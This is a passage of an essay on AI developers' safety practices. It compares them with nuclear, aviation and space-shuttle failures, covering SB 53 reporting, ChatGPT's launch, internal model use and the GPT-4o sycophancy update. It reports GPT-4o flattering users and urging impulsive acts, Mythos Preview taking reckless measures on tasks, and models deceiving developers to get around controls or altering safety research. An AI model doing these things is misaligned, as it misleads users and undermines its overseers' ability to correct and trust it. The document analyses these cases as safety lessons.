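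The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had not leaked a story about new model designs to the press, and did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had tried to follow company policy on the investigation while managers were still working out what that policy was. Balesni had been coordinating with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable by people. He said that senior staff supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang still had access to an executive's email from an earlier task and had asked IT staff to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

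OpenAI denied that it had punished them for speaking up. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Korbak said he had received no details of what he had done wrong and nothing in writing. METR declined to comment.

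These statements don't establish who is right about the conduct, but the effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on that. Even blame-free reporting allows discipline, but staff can tell discipline from punishment for speaking up only if they know what the offense was. If OpenAI had a clear rule and the three broke it, explaining the rule would reassure everyone else. The researchers asked for much the same thing, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups.

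The case also shows that researchers and companies can disagree about who counts as a colleague. Korbak and colleagues describe careers that included Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, before or between periods at OpenAI. People with this background will naturally regard METR's staff as fellow researchers, with whom they should share their work under Merton's first norm. Under a company's confidentiality policy, METR is an outsider with limited permission. Plant operators rarely face this conflict, because their profession has no comparable custom of sharing each week's work with people at other companies.

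### Telling the state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September, legally requires AI developers to report to a public authority. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

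The law defines an incident narrowly. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single event. Two others, the theft or alteration of a model and loss of control over it, count only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth kind, the closest to a near miss, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This counts even if no harm follows, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

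That exclusion protects developers who test thoroughly, since they would otherwise have more to report than careless ones. But it also means a developer may have nothing to report if one post-training run in ten produces a model that lies to its testers. In a research organization, most early warnings are likely to come from such tests.

The Hugging Face break-in also fell outside the law. The state said the break-in had not met the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attorney general had other powers. His office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for more details (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity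 incident notices*). In November it sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A subpoena can force a company to disclose what it knows, but only after investigators have heard of the event, and a company that expects a lawsuit will be careful about what it volunteers.

SB 53 also gives whistleblowers limited protection. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a suitable colleague about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors not accused in the complaint. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must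 meet a heavy burden, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on the pretraining team who notices something alarming probably has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and so might not cover a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside research groups. The three researchers at OpenAI might well have counted as covered employees, but the law would not have protected conversations with METR.

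The law provides for less independent oversight than an earlier draft. In 2025 a California Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then. The Legislature passed a version without this requirement. Large developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors and report how much those assessors were involved, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the general approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims, but it also recommends better assessment and fuller information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

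### Telling other companies

American aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a warning that one airline did not share with others. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, NASA began collecting reports from pilots of every airline. It removes the names, sends out alerts and publishes the reports in a database that anyone can search. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days.

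SB 53 provides no comparable way for incident reports to reach other developers. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor and other government bodies. From 2027, the emergency office must give the Legislature and governor a yearly summary that omits company names. Anonymity works for NASA because it receives reports from thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a summary detailed enough for other companies to learn from may also reveal which company reported the incident.

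Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it from the others. This would discourage companies from using others' information without sharing their own, but it would also keep warnings from the companies least inclined to share, which may need them most. Existing collections don't replace this kind of sharing. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when they wrote, but it covered tangible harm from systems already in use and left out near misses.

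An airline can admit that its pilots misread an instruction without revealing commercial secrets, but an AI developer that explains why a training run produced a deceptive model may have to describe the training. AI companies have still shared some safety information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones. They tested publicly available models, so neither learned what had gone wrong in the other's failed training runs.

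## ChatGPT as a research preview: where research ends and product begins

A nuclear plant under construction has no fuel, so it can't release radiation. Regulators usually require separate permission to load fuel, and the strict rules apply from then on, even though the plant may not sell electricity for months. Because of this line between design and operation, staff know when they have to stop improvising.

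AI developers have mostly treated public release as the point where research ends and product begins. OpenAI made that point harder to recognize in November 2022, when it opened ChatGPT to the general public and described it as research.

### A low-key launch

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a "research preview" that would be free to use while the company learned about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in a thread that Willison (2025) reproduced.

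"Research preview" was a fair description of the technology. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year, and OpenAI had refined it with much the same methods it had used for an older model, InstructGPT. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT made up plausible answers, could change its answer when a user rephrased the question, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI filtered unsafe content but expected the filter to miss some, and it ran a contest for user feedback with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

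OpenAI was much less prepared for the number of users. A 2023 article in The Atlantic, which Willison (2023) quotes, describes employees betting on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people used it within five days, according to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*. Many employees, including some in safety functions, didn't realize ChatGPT had launched. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. The Atlantic also reported that safety staff struggled afterwards to build a system to automatically ban repeat abusers. By January the bank UBS was estimating 100 million monthly users, and on February 1 OpenAI announced a $20 subscription.

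Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000. With the same model, it would harm about one person among the 100,000 users in the highest bet on ChatGPT's user numbers, and about 1,000 among the 100 million users it had in January. The word "research" described only OpenAI's intentions. The danger depended on how many people used ChatGPT and what they used it for.

OpenAI had reasons beyond research for releasing ChatGPT. Forbes reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favor of specialized tools and revived it when those failed to catch on internally. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* (2025) adds that managers told staff not to describe the release as a product launch, and that some employees feared it was unfinished. It also reports that Altman hoped both to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the chatbot. A release can be an experiment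 and a competitive move at once, so the label "research preview" wasn't exactly false. NASA chose the opposite kind of label when it declared the space shuttle "operational" after four test flights.

### Google keeps LaMDA indoors

Google announced a comparable model, LaMDA, in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT. It kept LaMDA largely in-house, though in August 2022 it began letting small groups of the public try a few narrow demonstrations. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google executives had repeatedly turned down requests from two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, to release a chatbot, saying that it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company.

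Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders told worried staff that a company of its size had more to lose from wrong answers than a start-up did. Within about two months they announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and in March 2023 they opened it to the public as an "experiment". Bloomberg reported that reviewers on Google's responsible innovation team had judged Bard unready and that their leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

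Google therefore kept research and products strictly separate until a competitor ignored that separation. Its caution probably spared some users bad advice, but it also led researchers to leave and left Google with less experience of how people use a chatbot. OpenAI hoped to gain that experience through iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive models and improving safeguards based on what their use reveals. In April 2023 Google merged its two leading AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind to speed up its work.

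### Why the two kinds of work collide

Both companies had to do two kinds of work that the organization theorist James March distinguished in a 1991 paper: exploration, which is search, experiment, play and discovery, and exploitation, which is refining and efficiently carrying out what an organization already knows how to do. Every organization needs both, but they compete for the same people and money, and each tends to crowd out the other.

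March thought exploitation had the advantage because its returns are quicker, more certain and closer to the people doing the work. A team that makes a chatbot 10 percent faster can show the result this month. A team with a new idea about learning will probably fail, and if it succeeds, someone else may get the benefit years later. Practice also improves existing methods, which makes any alternative look worse. But exploration can also crowd out exploitation. An organization that drops each new idea at the first disappointment never gets good at any of them, and its poor results lead it to try another. March and Daniel Levinthal later called this the failure trap.

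March's paper simulates how agreement can stop an organization from learning. The outside world is a set of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. The organization has 50 employees and an official doctrine. On each fact, an employee has either a belief or no opinion, and the doctrine includes either a position or none. In each round, an employee who differs from the doctrine on a fact adopts its position with probability p₁, while the doctrine moves toward the majority view among employees whose beliefs are more accurate than the doctrine. If p₁ is high, everyone soon agrees and any remaining errors become permanent, whereas a low p₁ lets unorthodox opinions last long enough for the correct ones to enter the doctrine.

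The pressure toward exploitation was visible at OpenAI by early 2026. Ten current and former employees said the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (*Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). Researchers on other projects had funding requests refused or cut, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI remained committed to long-term research and that deployment improves the science by speeding up feedback. He may well be right about the feedback, but March expects exploitation to crowd out exploration precisely because its feedback comes faster.

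Much safety research is exploration in March's sense, with distant and uncertain returns. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its new superalignment team, formed to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The next year, people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

### Separate units or versatile people

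Management scholars call the ability to manage both kinds of work organizational ambidexterity. Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly proposed in 1996 that companies put exploration and exploitation in separate units, each with its own staff, habits and measures of success, and connect them only through senior managers. Those managers would settle conflicts over money and decide when a discovery should move from one unit to the other.

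Cristina Gibson and Julian Birkinshaw argued in 2004 that people can also switch between the two modes within a single unit. An employee decides how to divide the week between serving current customers and working on something new. Gibson and Birkinshaw thought this works where managers set demanding standards, support their employees, and give them reasons to trust management.

The results for both remedies look good at first. O'Reilly and Tushman examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation and reported that more than 90 percent of those in separate but jointly led units succeeded, far more than under any other arrangement. Gibson and Birkinshaw surveyed 4,195 people in 41 business units and found that ambidextrous units performed better. Zi-Lin He and Poh-Kam Wong found that sales grew faster at manufacturers in Singapore and Malaysia that pursued both kinds of innovation. In 2013 Paulina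 Junni and colleagues pooled many such studies and found a positive link overall between ambidexterity and performance, though its strength varied with the setting and the methods.

The measures are weak, however. Gibson and Birkinshaw asked people to rate their unit's alignment, or how well its parts worked toward the same goals, and its adaptability. They multiplied the two ratings to get ambidexterity, so on a seven-point scale a lopsided unit with ratings of 7 and 3 scores 21, higher than a balanced unit with two 4s, which scores 16. Other researchers use the difference between the ratings, but then a company that is terrible at both looks as balanced as one that excels at both. Gibson and Birkinshaw also relied on managers' ratings of performance, and people who think their unit is doing well may rate everything about it generously. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether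 ambidexterity made a company successful or success funded the experiments. None of these studies measured accidents, so they offer no direct evidence that either remedy makes an organization safer.

### Where AI developers put their safety teams

At an AI developer, researchers who try new designs and training methods are exploring, while the product staff who keep a chatbot running for paying customers are exploiting. Post-training staff do both, since they experiment on a model that customers may be using within weeks. Safety staff also do both. They explore when they invent a test for an ability that no earlier model had, and they exploit when they run an established test on every new model, which should be routine.

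OpenAI began with something close to Tushman and O'Reilly's design. In 2020 it set up an Applied group to bring its research safely to the world, while the core of the company remained a research lab (The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work*). Its safety work has since moved toward the other remedy. After the leaders of the superalignment team quit in May 2024, OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research arm instead of keeping it separate. Holmes, of The Information, was somewhat skeptical. That October OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which Brundage had led, and moved its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). It later disbanded a mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams as well (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*).

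In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), Chen told staff that safety work had become harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. Chen wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

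The next change is disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave its biology and cybersecurity work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders of each area reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) presents both sides. Colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers hear about problems sooner. But when one team is responsible for judging whether a model is too dangerous, outsiders know whom to hold accountable.

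Google also moved research and product closer together. In April 2024 it transferred its remaining model-building teams and its responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. In October it moved the Gemini chatbot team there too, partly to get new models to users faster. Meta has gone back and forth. Its research lab, FAIR, worked at some distance from products for a decade until Mark Zuckerberg brought it closer to the generative AI group in January 2024. In August 2025 Meta divided its AI staff into four groups, for frontier models, research, products and infrastructure, all under Alexandr Wang. Two months later it cut about 600 jobs, largely sparing the frontier group.

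These changes came so often that nobody could have measured the effect of one before the next began. March's simulation does suggest a drawback to spreading safety staff among other teams. A safety researcher whose manager and closest colleagues all want to launch next month will probably adopt their view of the risks faster than one who works mostly with other safety researchers. However, INSAG wanted independent units to monitor safety work, not to do all of it. By that standard, OpenAI can reasonably put safety staff inside research, provided someone outside research can still stop a release.

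OpenAI has such a body on paper. In September 2024 it gave a board committee the power to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee's chair was Zico Kolter, who gave the lukewarm defense of alchemy in his keynote that year. Below the board, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, but under the policy OpenAI adopted in 2025, management decides whether to follow them. Google's reviewers could likewise object to Bard, but senior leaders from research, product and business made the decision.

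OpenAI held back an unreleased model, Astra, in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a "Critical" risk in cybersecurity, and that its policy committed it to pausing development of any model that reached that level. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The pause is evidence that the company could still stop, but not that a safety team could have forced it to stop against management's wishes.

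### A model at work before its release

The power to block a release, whoever holds it, is of limited use if the model is already doing important work. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, more than a month before announcing the model to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage of the system card in which Anthropic wrote that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more access and "less frequent human-interaction" than it gave earlier models. Anthropic also reported rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

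By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff "heavily" used one model, Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Its uses included writing software and generating training data (SiliconANGLE). Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2's risks, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

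A model that writes its developer's code and training data is in operation in the ordinary sense, even while it helps to design its successor. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered how a model with powerful access inside an organization might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. An outside customer could rarely give a model that opportunity.

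Developers have begun testing models for safety before their own staff use them. Before staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent, a group from alignment, interpretability and security spent 24 hours testing it, pursuing about a dozen lines of investigation in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use (*Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the system card). OpenAI announced in September that it had also set up an evaluation that could block a model from internal use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

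OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) goes further and describes safeguards applied during training. OpenAI reasoned that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, so it now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations whenever a sufficiently capable model has tools. This requirement is closer to the fuel-loading rule than a release date is, because it depends on what the model can do and what it can access. Small experimental models without tools can stay under looser rules, which matters to researchers who train many of them.

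But reactor staff know when they are loading fuel, whereas a developer has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and testing may require giving the model tools. OpenAI had been training Astra for some time before it decided on August 7 that the model might have reached the Critical level, and only then did it add further monitoring. A cautious developer could treat every model as dangerous until its tests were finished, but this would slow down work on many models that turn out to be harmless.

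### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, where to draw the line between research and product became a practical dispute. Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at the two companies, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps giving outsiders some of the benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. Others questioned whether the companies should train new models at all.

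Internal use removes some risks. A company knows who its employees are, can withdraw a model from them quickly, and doesn't face millions of strangers trying to bypass its safeguards. But internal use also tends to give the model access to valuable systems, including those that train and test other models. Outsiders have less chance to find faults, and rivals and governments may not know how far ahead the company is. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of models.

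If the strict rules began at release, they would never apply to a model that stayed internal. Current law only partly covers such models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. Some lawyers argue that European law exempts research and therefore doesn't cover pre-release testing.

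The review of Mythos Preview suggests that one inspection at first internal use is not enough, even if a developer's strict rules start then. Reactor crews start a new reactor at very low power and raise the power in steps, with tests at each. A developer could similarly give a new model access to unimportant code first, and to training systems and safety research much later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models because the model had proved unusually reliable. That would be a sensible reason for most software, but Anthropic was worried about rare failures, which a short period of reliable work is unlikely to reveal.

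## The space shuttle and GPT-4o: how known flaws come to seem acceptable

The space shuttle had returned safely from all 24 of its previous flights when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in one of the booster rockets had leaked hot gas. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had been finding damage in these joints for more than four years and kept concluding that the shuttle could fly with it.

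Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this case. AI developers also release systems with known faults, many of which they describe in system cards. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, although some of its testers thought something was wrong with it. The decision resembles the shuttle launch decision, but managers overriding a warning is not enough to count as normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense.

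### How damage became normal

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. Putty was meant to keep the burning gas away from both. The designers expected no gas to reach the rings, so any scorching was a departure from the design.

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a sequence of decisions that repeated from launch to launch. Inspectors found damage after a flight, and everyone at first took it as a sign of possible danger. Engineers then analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and they and the managers classed it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and came back. That success became a precedent, so the same damage no longer counted as a warning, and when worse damage appeared, people judged it against what they had already accepted.

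After the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring in one of the boosters by 0.053 inches. The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged two more rings. Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. NASA approved the next flight on this margin of about 5 percent and accepted that some erosion might occur. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published these measurements in 1986.

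In January 1985, gas got past the first sealing ring in a booster joint and, for the first time, heated the second. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable." That April, gas eroded the first ring in a joint at the nozzle end of a booster by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and eroded the second ring too. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, later explained that the calculation assumed the first ring would seal, and this one apparently never had.

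NASA blamed the April damage on a leak test that had been too gentle to reveal a bad seal, and doubled the test pressure on the nozzle joints. But NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and that gas reached the rings through these holes. As the test pressure rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent.

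### Following the rules

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. The commission had described managers who broke rules to stay on schedule. She closely studied the three most controversial cases and, in the thirteenth month, discovered that the managers had complied with NASA's rules in all three. She dropped her hypothesis and started again, eventually working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents.

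The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to see the phrase "acceptable risk" in the booster paperwork, and he compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase in the paperwork for other shuttle parts. It meant that someone had carried out a procedure described in a NASA document written before the first flight. The document explained that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything possible, and that they had to decide before each launch whether to accept it.

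The waivers had a similar explanation. In July 1985 NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of the April damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Members of the commission took the waivers to mean that he had ignored the constraint. According to Vaughan, a constraint at NASA required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and NASA was allowing an exception.

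She gives three reasons why the pattern lasted. Over successive flights, engineers and managers had come to share a belief that the joints were safe enough. Budget cuts and a crowded schedule made compromises between cost and safety seem ordinary. The people responsible for oversight also depended on the project's own engineers for information, which was condensed as it moved up the hierarchy. In early 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis of the joints reached the top review as a single page that didn't mention temperature.

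Her account is persuasive for most of the period but less so for the last months. The Presidential Commission found that NASA's rules required launch constraints to be reported to a higher level of management, but managers at that level apparently never heard about the O-ring constraint. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though Thiokol was still looking for a solution. When the engineer Brian Russell was asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

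Vaughan also plays down a July 1985 memo in which another Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned of a catastrophe. She points out that "catastrophe" was a standard category in NASA's ranking of failures. But Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to explain as standard terminology. When Vaughan showed her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected, complaining that she made them sound like puppets.

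Even with these exceptions, her finding is a problem for anyone who audits safety culture. An auditor who checked whether NASA held its reviews, recorded its exceptions and obtained the right signatures would have found much to approve of. To see the problem, the auditor would have had to ask how the amount of damage NASA accepted had changed since 1981.

### Twenty-three flights and their temperatures

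The night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest flight so far. Cold rubber is stiff. In a test the previous year, Thiokol had squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved them apart, as the joint did at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the second ring had only a fraction of a second to seal.

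The flight record seemed less clear because the managers looked only at the temperatures of the seven flights with damage. These were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no apparent pattern. The comparison left out the flights without damage, whereas papers in deep reinforcement learning often leave out the failures.

When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. (One of the 20 lost its boosters at sea, so inspectors had examined only 19.) If temperature made no difference, and seven of 23 flights had damage, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven is

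C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.004

or about one in 250, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flights from n.

Leak-test pressure could also explain the pattern, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised it to 200 pounds in these joints. But the pattern also appears among just the 15 flights from that point on. Six had damage, including all four cold ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the six is 15/1,365, or about one in 90. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the commission chose its dividing line between cold and warm flights after seeing the data. Its counts also cover only the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. The nozzle joints had trouble on about half of the warm flights, so an engineer who looked at all the joints together would have seen a weaker pattern.

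Challenger's joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Nobody could calculate from the flight record exactly what would happen at that temperature, but the record gave a reason to wait. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled their engineers. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA that the flight was unsafe. The people who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against launching.

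### Columbia and the label "operational"

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same sequence as before. The original design allowed for no foam strikes, but foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights with visual evidence to check. NASA already had a budget for replacing damaged tiles on the shuttle's surface, so it came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. It called them "in-family," meaning within past experience.

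The board compared this experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger departure from the design. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers set a deadline for a fix, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. NASA had never tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

This agreement between two investigations supports Vaughan's theory less than it seems to, because she worked on the second. In *NASA Revisited*, she recalls joining the board's staff and writing a chapter of its report. A footnote in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* identifies that chapter as the one comparing the two accidents.

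The board's most useful finding for AI developers is that NASA treated a developmental vehicle as an operational one. The board lists this mistake among the accident's organizational causes, along with schedule pressure and years of tight budgets. Engineers expect many parts of a developmental vehicle to behave oddly on every flight, so one more oddity does not alarm them. NASA kept that tolerance but flew the shuttle on an operational vehicle's schedule, which holds unless someone shows that a fault is serious. It did stop flights, sometimes for months, for faults that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it put off dealing with ambiguous ones.

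After Challenger, NASA promised to always treat the shuttle as experimental. In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes the relapse partly to the White House and Congress, whose budget decisions undid some of the reforms. In *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight* (2003), the board repeated that flying the shuttle was still a developmental activity.

An AI model in public use is in much the same position. Its developers are still finding out what it does, while hundreds of millions of people depend on it. The developers expect odd behavior from every new version, which makes it harder for them to recognize the odd behavior that should stop a release.

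### The GPT-4o update

By April 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. After the next one, which reached all users on April 25, ChatGPT became sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for advice on personal problems.

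OpenAI first explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that some of its testers had expressed doubts before the release.

The second account also explains how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

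An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery costs an answer one point on the main signal and earns it two points from users. If the signals have weights w₁ and w₂, flattery changes the total score by

2w₂ − w₁

which is positive once user feedback has more than half the weight of the main signal. Nobody has to want a flattering model for training to produce one.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of ability and behavior generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and its release checks did not include a test for it.

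OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable test results and the expert testers' vague unease, and it went with the results. It has since called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the affair was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the expert testers. The user trial was an especially poor check because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. It was unlikely to reveal a fault that came from training the model to please them.

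OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its approval rules so that problems such as sycophancy, invented facts, deception and unreliability could block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and add sycophancy tests to its release checks. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

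### One bad decision or a pattern

By Vaughan's definition, the April release by itself looks like a misjudgment rather than normalization, in which people accept a departure from a standard, see no harm, and then accept a larger one. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, set a standard by discouraging sycophancy, and there was also a warning. But OpenAI reversed its decision within days and tightened its rules, whereas NASA responded to nearly every new kind of damage by deciding it was acceptable.

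There are two reasons for doubt. First, Sam Altman said at the time that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, in a post quoted in Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior*. If so, at least one earlier update had also made the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI had left it in place. Second, OpenAI wrote that until then it had used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to block a launch, so it had become routine to measure these faults and release the model.

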